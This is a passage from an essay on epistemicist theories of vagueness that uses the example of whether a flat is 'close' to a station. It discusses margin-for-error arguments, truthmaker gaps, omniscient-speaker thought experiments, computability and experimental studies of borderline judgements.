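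| Phrase | Flats it covers with a constant margin of 100 m | Flats it covers with the varying margin |
|---|---|---|
| definitely close | up to 600 m | up to 600 m |
| not definitely not definitely close | up to 700 m | up to 650 m |
| definitely not definitely not definitely close | up to 600 m | up to 575 m |

The first and last phrases cover the same flats if the margin is constant, but if it varies, a flat at 590 metres satisfies the first and not the last. So Williamson hasn't ruled out that vagueness stops at some point, though the example doesn't show that it does. If it did stop, there would be some long phrase built from "definitely" and "close" whose limit vagueness didn't prevent us from finding.

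Williamson's argument also uses Distribution, the rule that whatever definitely follows from a definite claim is itself definite. Magidor thinks epistemicists should reject this rule. Her counterexample works only if "'Close' refers to being at most 700 metres away" is definite, even though what follows from it about which flats are close is borderline.

Williamson denies that the claim about reference is definite, because he treats "refers" as semantically plastic. John Hawthorne argued that "refers" could not be plastic, because people in some nearby situation would then say something false with "'Close' refers to being close". Magidor objects that "refers" might stand for a different relation in that situation, one that agrees with ours about everything there and differs only in more remote situations.

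Magidor's own argument starts from the proposal that, when we ask whether a true claim is borderline, we should hold fixed whatever ultimately makes it true. For "The flat is close", this is the flat's position, so the meaning of "close" can still vary. For "'Close' refers to being at most 700 metres away", it is the usage of "close", so "close" refers to exactly that property in every situation we need to consider. The claim about reference could be false in one of those situations only if "refers" had shifted in meaning, but then "'Close' refers to being close" would also be false. Williamson cannot allow that, because he thinks we know this truism. So the claim about reference is definite, and Distribution fails.

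One objection is that it could well be borderline whether people use "frequently" frequently. The truth of this claim depends on how people use the word, but if we hold all of that usage fixed, the word cannot change its meaning and the claim comes out definite. Magidor answers with a weaker requirement, that a claim is borderline only if it could have failed through a change of meaning while the fact it actually states remained the same. This leaves the usage of "frequently" some room to vary and still keeps the reference of "close" at 700 metres, which is all the argument needs.

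Giving up Distribution for "definitely" doesn't prevent us from extending our knowledge by inference. Nobody knows that "close" refers to being at most 700 metres away, so nobody can use that premise to work out which flats are close. But Magidor's result fits badly with the original explanation, in which vagueness was supposed to keep us from knowing where "close" stops. A claim that states the cutoff turns out to be definite, so our ignorance of it must be of some other kind, as Magidor accepts.

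Epistemicists might not need the word "definitely". Domosławski (2023), in *Defining Definiteness*, points out that for an epistemicist the word marks safety from one source of error, shifts in meaning. Poor eyesight is another source of error, and we don't need a special operator for safety from that, though Domosławski still defines one for "definitely". If epistemicists can do without the operator, the puzzles about it belong mainly to the logic of vagueness, and the earlier objections about safety and methods matter more to whether we have explained our ignorance.

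### Truths that nothing makes true

Sorensen has an explanation that doesn't depend on small shifts in meaning. He thinks that when a borderline claim is true, nothing in the world makes it true. A truthmaker is whatever makes a claim true, and Jago (2013) names the view in *The Problem with Truthmaker-Gap Epistemicism*. If the flat at 650 metres is close, then on this view no fact about the flat, the station or the English language makes it close. An investigation has nothing to detect, so anyone who believes the truth does so by luck.

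Sorensen's account meets Wright's demand for an explanation that covers every method. It also answers those who ask what could make one flat close and the next one not close, since Sorensen agrees that nothing could. The drawback is that two possible worlds could be alike in every other fact, including every fact about usage, and still differ over whether the flat is close. Williamson's claim that meaning supervenes on use was meant to avoid this.

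Jago's objection is that the view leaves no proper room for borderline cases of "definitely close". On Sorensen's view, a claim like the one about the flat is definite if and only if it has a truthmaker. The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that it is definite that a flat at 580 metres is close. Then something makes this true. Call it t.
2. The existence of t is enough to make "t exists" true. So "t exists" has a truthmaker, and it is definite that t exists.
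3. A truthmaker could not have existed without making its claim true. What is necessary is definite, on Sorensen's view, so it is definite that if t exists, it makes the claim about the flat true.
4. So it is definite that the claim has a truthmaker, which means that it is definite that the claim is definite.

So whatever is definite is definitely definite. Suppose it is borderline whether the claim about some flat is definite. Then the claim isn't definitely definite, so it isn't definite. But this answers a borderline question, and we weren't supposed to be able to work out the answer to one. Sorensen himself accepts that there are borderline cases of borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example: it is as hard to say when twilight begins as to say whether a moment in twilight is still day.

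Sorensen might reject line 3 by saying that the flat itself is the truthmaker, provided that it is near enough to the station. The flat could then have existed without making the claim true. But every close flat would then make it true that it was close, so every close flat would be definitely close, and no borderline claim of this kind would be true. Jago uses the same reasoning about the claim that a man called Boris is fat.

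Bobzien's *Columnar Higher-Order Vagueness, or Vagueness is Higher-Order Vagueness* offers a theory of higher-order vagueness in a logic that includes the principle Jago finds damaging. So the principle alone doesn't rule out higher-order vagueness, and Jago agrees that the two are consistent. But every epistemicist has to allow borderline claims to be true, so Sorensen could borrow this solution only if it allowed that too. Williamson has an advantage here because nearness isn't transitive on his account, so a claim can be definite without being definitely definite.

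### Uncertainty about how sure to be

A recent proposal still treats vagueness as a matter of what we can know, but explains it by our uncertainty about our own opinions. Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, says you have higher-order uncertainty if you are uncertain what opinions you should have. For example, a checker may be unsure whether a flat 650 metres away is close, and also unsure how confident to be that it is.

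Dai (2026), in a conference talk that follows work by Dorst from the same year, argues that our inability to tell similar cases apart cannot alone explain vagueness, because such an explanation undermines itself. According to Dai, the margin principle assumes gradualness and that we cannot discriminate just-noticeable differences, the smallest that people can detect. Dai thinks the gradualness assumption conflicts with experimental data and would restrict the other. Dai appeals to higher-order uncertainty to explain the patterns that are not gradual, and cites psychological work on discrimination and on people's awareness of their own thinking.

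Égré and Bonnay (2010), in *Vagueness, uncertainty and degrees of clarity*, had already compared Williamson's model with others and proposed degrees of clarity. They took the idea from signal detection theory, which treats perception as a noisy signal that we compare with a threshold. Such a model suits "red" or "loud", since people apply those words by looking and listening. It suits our example of the flat less well, because the checker has a good measurement and any remaining noise has little to do with the doubt about "close".

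The checker may still be uncertain how confident to be at 650 metres, so the proposal could cover the flat without relying on perception. But Dorst holds that such rational uncertainty is pervasive. If so, it doesn't distinguish a borderline case from a hard question about a missing document. It also doesn't obviously explain why nobody could ever find the cut-off, since people sometimes overcome their uncertainty about how to weigh evidence. For now the proposal looks more promising as an account of how people hesitate than as an explanation of why the cut-off is unknowable.

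### Cut-offs without an explanation

If there are cut-offs and none of these explanations works, a checker can judge flats as well as before. A flat at 100 metres is close, and one at five kilometres isn't. But the checker loses the reason for treating a withheld verdict at 650 metres as final. On Williamson's account, nobody could have known whether that flat was close, so gathering more evidence would have been pointless. Without that account, the checker has missed an answer that exists, and nobody can say whether a better method would find it.

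On the margin account, the owner of a program that accepts flats up to 600 metres away could know that the program was sound, but the owner of one that accepts flats up to 650 metres away could not, because slightly different usage would have made the second program accept false claims. If Magidor and Kearns are right that knowledge doesn't require this kind of safety, that argument no longer shows that the second owner lacks this knowledge. It might even be possible to know that both programs are sound. But the owners would have no new way of finding out, and the only reason left for preferring 600 metres to 650 would be that people hesitate less over a flat at 600.

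## Could a more powerful verifier find the boundary?

Perhaps somebody with better methods could say whether the flat at 650 metres is close. Sorensen makes this possibility more precise by distinguishing relative from absolute borderline cases. A particular method of inquiry cannot settle a relative borderline case, whereas no possible method could settle an absolute one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Vagueness* entry gives the example of murder inquiries that stalled because the suspect had an identical twin. Once detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints, they could settle some of these cases, which had been borderline only relative to the older methods. People can also give up on a question too early. A snake's tail begins where the rib cage ends, even though "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds unanswerable.

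Even "heap", the oldest example of a vague word, may have a boundary we can find. Domosławski mentions Hart's 1992 argument that the smallest stable heap of sand has four grains, three at the bottom and one on top. If Hart is right, philosophers since Eubulides have mistaken a natural boundary for vagueness. There is no comparable natural boundary for flats at around 650 metres, so a better method for finding the boundary of "close" would have to work from facts about language.

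Epistemicists disagree about whether such a method is possible. Weatherson (2003), in *Review of "Vagueness and Contradiction"*, explains that on the orthodox view our ignorance comes from limited powers of discrimination, so a more discerning observer, such as God, could know where the boundary is. Sorensen denies this. Beall, reviewing Sorensen's *Vagueness and Contradiction*, says that Williamson tries to explain only relative borderline cases, while Sorensen counts only absolute ones as vagueness.

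Sorensen thinks that even God, if competent in English, could not know where the boundary is. One of his reasons is that a competent user of "close" has to believe every sentence of the form "If a flat at n metres is close, so is one at n + 1 metres". One of these sentences is false, and anybody who believes it cannot know where the boundary is. Weatherson replies that accepting all these sentences may be worthwhile for us, since we gain many true beliefs along with one false one, but God can have the true beliefs without the false one. It is also hard to see why an epistemicist should think that God can't know more about our language than we do. A verifier could presumably study English from outside, as a linguist studies a foreign language, without adopting its speakers' mistakes.

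Sorensen's other reason is his view that nothing makes a true borderline claim true. He supports it with a card that has one sentence on each side, each meaning that the other is false. If the two sentences have truth values, one is true and the other false, but anything that could make one true could equally make the other true. So the true one is true without anything making it true. Sorensen admits that extending this to vagueness is speculative. The card shows at most that some truths have nothing making them true, and "The flat is close" doesn't refer to its own truth value the way the card's sentences do. Williamson's version of epistemicism therefore leaves open that a more powerful verifier could find the cut-off.

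### Omniscient speakers

Williamson has used an imaginary verifier of unlimited power to argue against theories that put vagueness in the meanings of words. Suppose that several speakers know everything about the flats and about English. We lead them out from the station one metre at a time and ask at each flat whether it is close. We tell them to say "yes" only where the word requires it, even if it allows them to say "yes" further out. They all say "yes" at 100 metres and have stopped by five kilometres. If one speaker went on for longer than another, that speaker would be saying "yes" where the word did not require it. Williamson concludes that they would all stop at the same flat, and that any omniscient speaker could therefore find the boundary that was supposed not to exist.

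Dorr examines a simpler version, in which the instruction is to say "yes" if and only if the flat in front of you is close. If every speaker obeys it, either they all say "yes" or none of them does. But suppose Ann says "yes" at 650 metres and Ben keeps quiet. For a supervaluationist, Ann obeyed on every precisification that counts the flat as close, and Ben obeyed on all the others. So it is true that exactly one of them obeyed, but nothing settles which. Knowing everything would not have helped them do better, so we have no reason to expect them to act alike. We could define a cooperative speaker as one who acts as if they wanted only to obey the instruction, but then nothing would settle whether Ann or Ben was cooperative.

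Hawthorne (2005), in *Vagueness and the mind of God*, asks what a supervaluationist should expect an omniscient speaker to say. Hawthorne defines an omniscient being as one that believes exactly what is definitely the case, so at 650 metres God believes neither that the flat is close nor that it isn't. A cooperative God also follows a rule Hawthorne calls Tracking, on which it is definite that God says "yes" if and only if the flat is close. So where it is unsettled whether the flat is close, it is also unsettled whether God has said "yes". As the walk goes on, the word gradually changes into something that is definitely not "yes", and there is no flat at which God stops saying it.

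A mumble would not satisfy this rule. As Dorr notes about speakers who mumble, how we make "says 'yes'" exact has no connection with how we make the other vague word exact, which here is "close". A strict standard for saying "yes" could be combined with a generous standard for "close", and then God would have broken the rule by mumbling.

In *God's Silence*, Paganini (2012) makes a different objection. If the flat at 650 metres is definitely a borderline case, God knows this, and the most helpful answer is "It's borderline". That answer is definitely not "yes", nor is it a blurred "yes". So a cooperative God would not follow Tracking.

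Paganini then argues that no other rule would work. We might tell God to say "yes" to the flats that are definitely close, "borderline" to those that are definitely borderline, "borderline whether it's borderline" where that is definite, and so on. If these answers covered every flat, the row would have sharp divisions. A supervaluationist who denies such divisions must accept that some flats fit none of the descriptions, and that we can say nothing true about whether they are close except tautologies. We can't tell God to stay silent at those flats either, because the instruction would have to describe them. Paganini concludes that if supervaluationism is correct, an omniscient being cannot cooperate in the experiment, so the experiment counts neither for nor against the theory.

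This conclusion assumes that vagueness leaves no sharp division at any level. A supervaluationist could give up that assumption and accept an exact limit to the definitely close flats, but would then have a hidden boundary too. Dorr's objection doesn't depend on this assumption, and it is enough to stop Williamson's argument. The experiment then shows only that if "close" has a cut-off, as epistemicism holds, a being who knew everything would know it, not how a verifier that didn't already know the cut-off could find it.

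### What a calculation would need

To calculate the cut-off for "close", a verifier would need to know all the facts about how people use the word and the rule by which those facts determine its meaning. Barney, the omniscient speaker in Domosławski's puzzle, has this knowledge for "rich". The margin-for-error argument would not apply to such a verifier, because if people had used "close" a little more strictly, it would have started from different facts and correctly reached a different cut-off. According to Domosławski, Williamson accepts that somebody could have such "bizarre" knowledge of what look to us like borderline cases.

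We could even learn the cut-off from such a verifier. Domosławski points out that if Barney told his neighbours that he was keeping the cut-off for "rich" at $40,000, they would know it too, because he is a reliable source. But Barney controls what "rich" means. A verifier that only studied "close" might change the word's meaning by publishing a figure, if enough people followed it.

A larger collection of text supplies at most part of the facts about how people use a word. Those facts include what people are disposed to say, not only what they have said, and nobody ever described most of the flats that someone might have called close. Most sentences that call a flat close probably don't give the distance, and many come from letting agents, who have a reason to stretch the word.

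In the toy model of 1,001 speakers, where the majority fixes the cut-off, more text might not help much. Suppose we can tell from what people have written that 480 of them would call a flat at 700 metres "close" and another 480 would not call one at 600 metres "close", but we know nothing about the other 41. If the cut-off lies between 600 and 700 metres, it is the greatest distance at which at least 21 of those 41 would say "close", so another million pages by the other 960 speakers would not help us find it.

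Suppose we question the 41 and find that all their limits lie between 600 and 700 metres. We still need the rule. A majority takes 501 speakers, so the majority rule puts the cut-off in that range. A rule that requires 60% of speakers takes 601, so it puts the cut-off below 600 metres, because no more than 521 would call a flat at 600 metres close. Both rules give the right verdicts at 100 metres and at five kilometres, so we cannot tell which is correct by checking them against clear cases.

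It is hard to say what evidence would reveal the boundary. If Williamson is right to question the assumption that all truths are accessible from scientific ones, a verifier with unlimited time to think could know every scientific truth about English speakers and still be unable to derive the cut-off. More computing power would help with the survey, but nobody has shown that it would help find the rule.

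### Where a classifier draws the line

A trained classifier can draw an exact line without any theory of meaning. Égré describes one that sorts images of plants. Engineers train it on labelled images by minimising a loss function. The trained model then scores each new image for every class and converts the scores into probabilities. With only two classes, somebody still has to choose how high the probability must be before the label applies. Égré notes that this choice depends partly on utility, meaning how much we mind each kind of mistake.

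Suppose that we train a model on many people's verdicts about flats, and that it gives a flat at d metres this probability of being labelled "close":

p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^((d − 650)/50))

If wrongly accepting a flat is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, we should accept when the probability is at least 0.5, which puts the line at 650 metres. If a renter with a bad knee thinks wrong acceptances are four times as bad, the threshold should be 0.8, which moves the line in to about 580 metres. For an agent who minds wrong rejections four times as much, the threshold is 0.2 and the line is at about 719 metres. The use of the word "close" is the same in all three cases, so at most one of these lines can be the word's cut-off, and the training gives us no reason to think that any of them is.

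The labels cannot establish that the boundary of "close" lies where the model's probability is 0.5. A 60% rule fits the same labels as a majority rule, but puts the line at about 630 metres instead of 650. If the majority did fix the meaning of "close", and the people who labelled the flats were a fair sample of English speakers, we would have only a sampling problem. The model's probability falls from 50% at 650 metres to 49.5% at 651, and it would take about 40,000 answers about a single distance to distinguish a difference of that size from chance. Collecting them would be expensive but possible, so the obstacle would be relative.

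### Undecidable sentences

Epistemicists have often compared hidden cut-offs with mathematical truths that we cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a program can list, leaves some arithmetical sentences neither proved nor disproved. Most mathematicians still regard such sentences as true or false. The comparison holds insofar as a claim can have a truth value that a given method will never reveal, so epistemicism isn't absurd merely because it implies this about "close".

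Dean and Sanders (2025) make the comparison more precise in *From Real Analysis to the Sorites Paradox via Reverse Mathematics*. Reverse mathematics is the study of which axioms a theorem needs. They observe that in a sorites with steps of a fixed size, the boundary is probably a number we can write down in full, so the claim that nobody could know it even in principle is hard to defend.

This is too quick as an objection to epistemicism. For every whole number of metres there is a program that prints it, so some program prints the right cut-off, but we don't know which one. Epistemicists say we cannot pick out the right number, not that it is too complicated to write down. The observation does show that if we move flats one metre at a time, uncomputability can't explain our ignorance of the cut-off.

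If distance varies continuously, the boundary could be a number that no program can calculate. Dean and Sanders use a construction called a Specker sequence, which we can adapt to distances:

1. Number all computer programs from 0 upwards, and list the numbers of those that eventually halt, without repeats. A program can produce this list, but no program can decide for every number whether it will ever appear.
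2. Start with a total of zero. Whenever a number k appears, add 1/2^(k+1) kilometres.
3. The total keeps rising but never passes one kilometre, so it approaches a limit. Call it s.
4. Suppose that we could calculate s as exactly as we liked. To decide whether k will ever appear, we could wait until the total was within 1/2^(k+1) of s. If k had not appeared by then, it never would, because adding its share would take the total past s.
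5. No program can decide this for every k. So no program can calculate s as exactly as we like.

If "close" stopped at s, we could find better and better lower limits for the boundary without ever knowing how far below it they were. The number 0 might turn up after a billion steps and raise the lower limit by half a kilometre. Dean and Sanders suggest that this could illustrate Williamson's claim that meaning depends on use in a chaotic way. The example also gives one way to understand the idea that there is no boundary to find. If the only distances are those that a program can calculate, every distance is either less or greater than s, so none of them is the boundary.

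But a verifier could do much better with s than with the actual word "close". It could keep adding to the total and accept a flat as soon as the total passed the flat's distance. We could prove that this verifier was sound and that it would eventually accept every flat nearer than s. Its only limitation would be that it might never be able to determine whether to keep waiting on a flat it had not yet accepted. We can prove this much because the first three steps define s completely, even though we can't calculate it. We don't have such a definition of "close", though if we knew that the majority rule was correct, we would only need to count.

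The comparison also fails when we consider stronger methods. Dean and Sanders begin with a weak system that covers computable mathematics but leaves undecided whether s lies inside the interval that the totals mark out. A stronger system proves that s exists and lies just outside. Mathematicians have other reasons to accept the stronger system, since many ordinary theorems about limits depend on it. We could add "Flats are close up to 700 metres and no further" to our beliefs about English without contradicting anything we know. But the same is true of 690 metres, and nothing else we care about depends on which we choose.

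If a program used stronger axioms to settle an undecided sentence, it could print the proof, and a small proof checker could confirm each step. A program that put the cut-off for "close" at 643 metres could likewise print its survey of usage and its arithmetic. But it would have to take as a premise some rule for deriving the word's meaning from its use, and another program could start from a different rule and derive 620 metres just as correctly.

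## Do speakers treat borderline cases as facts they do not know?

Even if nobody can calculate a cut-off for "close", people might use the word as if it had one. A checker who has measured a flat as 650 metres from the station doesn't want to say that it is close or that it isn't. Epistemicists attribute this to ignorance. If ordinary speakers see it that way too, they should say "I don't know" as naturally here as they do when they have no idea how far away a flat is.

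### Why "I don't know" can mislead

Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, argues that our reluctance to answer "yes" or "no" in borderline cases has nothing to do with ignorance. Suppose you can see a glass just well enough to know that it is between 60 and 70 per cent full, and a friend who can't see it asks whether it is at least 65 per cent full. You should say "I don't know". But if your friend asks whether the glass is pretty full, "I don't know" would be a bad answer, because your friend would think that you couldn't see the glass very well. "It's about two-thirds full", "Sort of" and "It's a borderline case" are better answers.

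"Yes" and "no" are bad answers too, because either would give your friend a wrong idea of how much water there is. In a made-up example, your friend divides the glass into ten equal bands and gives each a 10% chance of containing the water level. Speakers always say "yes" above the 60–70 band and "no" below it. If the level is in that band and speakers must choose, half say "yes", and hearing "yes" raises your friend's credence (degree of belief) in that band from 10% to about 14%. If 80% of speakers hedge there instead and the rest split evenly, "yes" lowers the credence from 10% to about 3%, and "no" lowers it to under 2%. A hedge would identify the band exactly. So once people start to hedge in borderline cases, a plain answer there becomes more misleading, which gives everyone a further reason to hedge.

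None of this requires the speaker to be ignorant of anything about the glass. Dorr imagines two foragers who signal to each other with a hoot for a tree with a lot of fruit and a yelp for a tree with little. A forager who finds a tree with 65 fruit may have counted every one, but if her partner can see that she has found a tree, she still does best to keep quiet, because either sound would mislead him.

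An epistemicist has a fairly good reply. Saying "I don't know" about the glass might be true but misleading, because listeners would assume that the speaker can't see it clearly, which is the usual reason for not knowing. True answers often mislead. For example, if someone asks whether there is water in a glass that holds only a few drops, a bare "yes" is true but gives the wrong impression.

### Breaking the rules of the language

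Dorr needs a way to distinguish the few drops from the glass that is two-thirds full, since a plain answer misleads in both cases and only the second involves vagueness. The proposal, which follows David Lewis, appeals to the conventions that make a language what it is:

- A sentence is forbidden to a speaker if a convention of the language tells people in that speaker's situation to try not to say it. Otherwise it is permitted.
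- A sentence is determinately true if it is permitted and its negation is forbidden.
- A sentence is indeterminate if neither it nor its negation is determinately true.

If a glass contains a few drops of water, speakers are permitted to say "There is water in the glass" and forbidden to say "There is no water in the glass." If a glass is about two-thirds full, "It is pretty full" and "It is not pretty full" have the same status. Dorr leans towards saying that both are permitted, because "Yes, it's about two-thirds full" and "No, it's about two-thirds full" both sound more or less acceptable.

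This analysis conflicts with something that nearly everyone in the debate accepts, that nobody can know the answer in a borderline case. The conflict takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose that nobody can know the answer in a borderline case. Then you don't know that the glass is pretty full, and you don't know that it is not.
2. If the glass were pretty full and you didn't know it, your ignorance would help to explain why you don't say "yes". But on this theory, ignorance plays no part in your reluctance. So it is not the case that the glass is pretty full and you don't know it.
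3. By line 1, you don't know it. So the glass is not pretty full.
4. The same reasoning about "no" shows that the glass is pretty full, which contradicts line 3.

Dorr gives up line 1, holding that it is indeterminate whether you know the answer, not that you do know it. This is just as indeterminate as whether the glass is pretty full. The argument that even gap theorists must admit ignorance then fails too, because Dorr accepts "either the flat is close or it isn't" but rejects "we know neither". Otherwise Dorr would have to say in all seriousness that the glass is either pretty full or not and that no human being can know which, and Dorr thinks sentences like this are what people find incredible in epistemicism.

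Dorr's theory has a serious drawback. Most people who regard a glass as a borderline case would say that they don't believe it is pretty full. Dorr has to answer that it is indeterminate whether they believe it, and that they may be misdescribing what they find by introspection. Still, we can test the theory against behaviour. If people don't regard borderline cases as hidden facts, they should seldom choose "I don't know" when offered it.

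### Asking people for the boundary

Several experiments have compared what people say about borderline cases with what the theories lead us to expect. Besides epistemicism and gap theories, they bring in dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. A dialetheist about vagueness holds that a borderline statement is both true and false. If people's answers simply followed one of these theories, they would look like this for a man of borderline height:

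| Question | Epistemicism | Gap theory (supervaluationism) | Dialetheism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is "He is tall" true? | it is true or false, but nobody knows which | it is neither true nor false | it is both true and false |
| How do the lowest height for "true" and the highest height for "false" compare? | they meet at the cut-off | there is a gap between them | they overlap |
| Is "He is tall and he is not tall" true? | no | no | yes |

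Bonini, Osherson, Williamson and a colleague (1999), in *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, tested the second row with questionnaires for 652 students at Italian universities. One group gave the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, and another gave the greatest height that makes it false. In one study, the averages were about 180 cm and 164 cm respectively. Answers for "old" (77 and 62 years) and for a "long" film (165 and 122 minutes) showed similar gaps.

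Gap theories predict this result, but Bonini and colleagues argued that epistemicism predicts it too, if people would sooner withhold a word than misapply it. Unsure where the boundary is, each group would then name a height it was confident lay on the correct side. To support this, they asked other students about a boundary that exists but that the students didn't know, the average height of 30-year-old Italians. The students' answers again left a gap, averaging 171 cm for the smallest height that is at least average and 150 cm for the greatest height that is below average. The researchers concluded that people treat "tall" like a word with a sharp boundary whose location they don't know.

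Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011), in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, found a flaw in the wording. The form asked for the smallest height, but students answered by completing a sentence saying that it is true to call a man tall if his height is at least a certain number of centimetres. Any large enough number makes that sentence true, even 500. When Serchuk and colleagues gave the same form to Canadian students, they found gaps for all three words, though the gap for "tall" was only about five centimetres. When they asked other students only for the smallest or greatest height, the gaps disappeared. The answers for "tall" overlapped, with averages of 167 cm for "true" and 174 cm for "false", and there was no significant difference for "old" or "long".

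Dialetheists would expect an overlap, but Serchuk and colleagues sensibly don't treat this one as evidence for dialetheism. The heights given for "false" had a standard deviation of 68 cm, so some answers must have been absurd. The question also assumes that there is a smallest height at which a man is tall. Many theories deny this, and on Williamson's theory nobody is justified in saying what that height is.

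The comparison with average height is weak as well. Even with the original wording, the Canadian students showed no significant gap for average age or average film length. People also often call somebody "average height" without a calculated figure in mind. Where the answers about "tall" and "average height" are similar, people may be treating "average height" as vague, which would not support epistemicism.

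### Tall and not tall

Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, avoided asking for a boundary. They showed 76 students at a Canadian university a picture of five men in a police line-up, from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches tall, and asked them to mark statements about each man as "true", "false" or "can't tell". At the two extremes nearly everyone agreed about who was tall. For the man in the middle, at 5 feet 11 inches (180 cm), they answered as follows:

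| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

The last column is hard to reconcile with the view that speakers regard such cases as unknown. Bonini and colleagues assumed that people are cautious near a boundary they can't locate. If so, "can't tell" was the most cautious answer on the form, but hardly anybody chose it for the two simple statements. (A referee suggested that "can't tell" may sound too much like giving up.) An epistemicist can point out that 48 of the 76 students called one of the simple statements true and the other false, as bivalence requires. But these students gave definite answers to a question that epistemicists think nobody can answer.

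The students were more willing to deny a statement than to assert its opposite. About 45% called "He is tall" false, but only 25% called "He is not tall" true. A gap theorist can explain this by supposing that people tick "false" when they mean "not true". Supervaluationists have more trouble explaining the last two rows, because both statements are false on every precisification and about half of the students accepted them. Dialetheists expect people to accept these statements, but also to accept both of the simple ones, which only three students did. Of the 34 who agreed that the man was tall and not tall, 11 had called both halves of that statement false.

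Alxatib and Pelletier think that listeners switch between two readings of "tall", a strong one that requires a man to be tall on every precisification and a weak one that requires only one. We normally take a speaker to mean the strong reading because it is more informative, and on that reading a borderline man is neither "tall" nor "not tall". But "tall and not tall" could never be true on the strong reading, so we fall back on the weak one, on which it describes exactly the borderline cases. This fits the odd pattern of answers well. An epistemicist could also use this explanation by treating the contradiction as a colloquial way of saying "borderline", but would then need to explain why so few people answer "can't tell" to the simple statements.

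Ripley (2011) found in *Contradictions at the borders* that many people fully accept contradictions about borderline cases. In the experiment, 149 students at the University of North Carolina looked at seven pairs of shapes, in which a circle came steadily closer to a square. For every pair, each student rated the same sentence, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). Epistemicists and supervaluationists should expect a 1 every time, but only 14 students answered that way. About half (76) gave ratings that rose to a peak somewhere in the middle and then fell. The students' highest ratings averaged 5.3, and the most common was 7. These ratings are also too high for the theory that truth comes in degrees, under which a contradiction can be at most half true.

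Perhaps the students applied one standard of nearness in the first half of the sentence and another in the second, and so weren't accepting a contradiction. To test this, Ripley gave some of them the sentence "The circle both is and isn't near the square", which uses "near" only once. They agreed with it about as much. A change of standard could still explain the results if it happened while people were judging the sentence, and Ripley regards this as one of the two best explanations. The other is dialetheism, which Ripley defends, although a dialetheist has to explain why agreement wasn't even higher.

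An epistemicist could say that the students made a mistake, but it would have to be one that people make about circles in the middle and not at either end. Sorensen's idea that competent speakers believe every instance of the tolerance principle doesn't predict this pattern.

### When the form offers ignorance as an answer

The most direct test comes from another experiment by Serchuk and colleagues. They asked 350 students in Calgary to imagine a woman, Susan, who is somewhere between women who are clearly rich and women who are clearly not. (About half of the students had "heavy" instead of "rich".) The students then chose one of six descriptions of the sentence "Susan is rich":

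| Answer | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| not true, but also not false | 104 | 30% |
| partially true and partially false | 76 | 22% |
| false | 70 | 20% |
| true or false, but I don't know which | 42 | 12% |
| both true and false | 30 | 9% |
| true | 28 | 8% |

The fourth answer states the epistemicist's view plainly, and only one student in eight chose it. This is more striking because nobody had told the students how much money Susan had, so they had an ordinary reason to plead ignorance as well. The most popular answer fits the gap theorists' view, but fewer than a third of the students chose it, and the description of Susan as in between may have nudged students towards the middle options.

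Only 19% of the students called "Susan is rich and Susan is not rich" true, compared with 45% for "tall and not tall" in the line-up. Serchuk and colleagues suggest that it matters whether people see the case or only read a description. The answer options may matter too. If people accept "tall and not tall" partly to convey that a man is a borderline case, they have less need to when the form offers other ways to say so.

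39% of the students called "Either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich" false, although epistemicists, supervaluationists and dialetheists all count it as true. Dorr had already proposed that people resist such sentences because "either … or" invites the question "Which?", and in a borderline case we have no straightforward answer. Sentences of this form sound fine when we really are ignorant of a fact. A scientist who has dissected an alien's eye can say "Their sun must be red or orange" without sounding odd, because "I don't know" is then a good answer to "Which?". The contrast suggests that people do distinguish borderline cases from facts they don't know, even if they can't say how.

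### What the answers leave open

These results count against the psychological claim that people think of "tall" as having a sharp boundary whose location they don't know, but they don't show that the word has no such boundary. Epistemicism is a theory of what words mean, and everyone could be wrong about whether "tall" has a cut-off that nobody can locate. A survey records part of how people use the word, but not the rule by which use determines meaning.

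Serchuk and colleagues point out that nearly every theory of vagueness can explain a gap between the thresholds for "true" and "false", an overlap, or neither, given a suitable assumption about which mistakes people prefer to make. An epistemicist can explain an overlap by saying that people are careless with vague words, and could have explained coinciding thresholds by saying that both groups had come close to the cut-off.

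Two theories sometimes predict the same answers. In *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences*, Cremers and Kalvelyte (2024) asked 295 people online to rate how well a word such as "tall" applied to each of eight items, and then to rate whole sentences such as "All of the students are tall". The most accurate of three logics with degrees of truth gives "A and B are tall" the lower of the two individual ratings, so if A rates 0.8 and B rates 0.6, the sentence gets 0.6.

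Cremers and Kalvelyte then proved that, for the sentences they had tested, this logic is equivalent to a probabilistic version of epistemicism. For example, if a single hidden cut-off applies to both students, both are tall exactly when the shorter one is, so the probability that both are tall is the probability that the shorter one is, again 0.6. We therefore could not tell from any ratings of these sentences whether people were reporting degrees of truth or their uncertainty about a cut-off.

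Égré favours a mixed description, in which the meaning of "tall" leaves a threshold open and speakers are also uncertain about the facts. That seems reasonable as psychology, but it doesn't settle whether anything in the language sets the threshold that speakers leave open.

### Choosing between "unknown" and "borderline"

Dorr's point about the glass helps settle what a verifier should report when it withholds a verdict, whichever theory is correct. Suppose a renter asks whether a flat is close to the station and the verifier returns "unknown". The renter will probably assume that nobody has found out the distance, and may measure the route only to get the 650 metres the verifier already had. If the verifier returns "borderline" instead, the renter can understand that it has the distance and that the doubt is about the word "close". The renter can then stop looking for data and decide whether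 650 metres is too far to walk.

Epistemicists can also use the label "borderline". On their view, "unknown" is true of the flat but misleading in the same way as "yes" about the glass with a few drops in it. "Borderline" doesn't commit the verifier to a theory, whereas "neither true nor false" commits it to gap theory and "true or false, but nobody can know which" commits it to epistemicism.

The verifier should answer "unknown" if the only record places the flat somewhere between 100 metres and five kilometres away. The flat may be a borderline case, but the verifier can't tell yet. If the flat is 300 metres away on one map and 650 on another, the verifier should report that it is either clearly close or borderline, depending on which map is right. A better map would settle the question.

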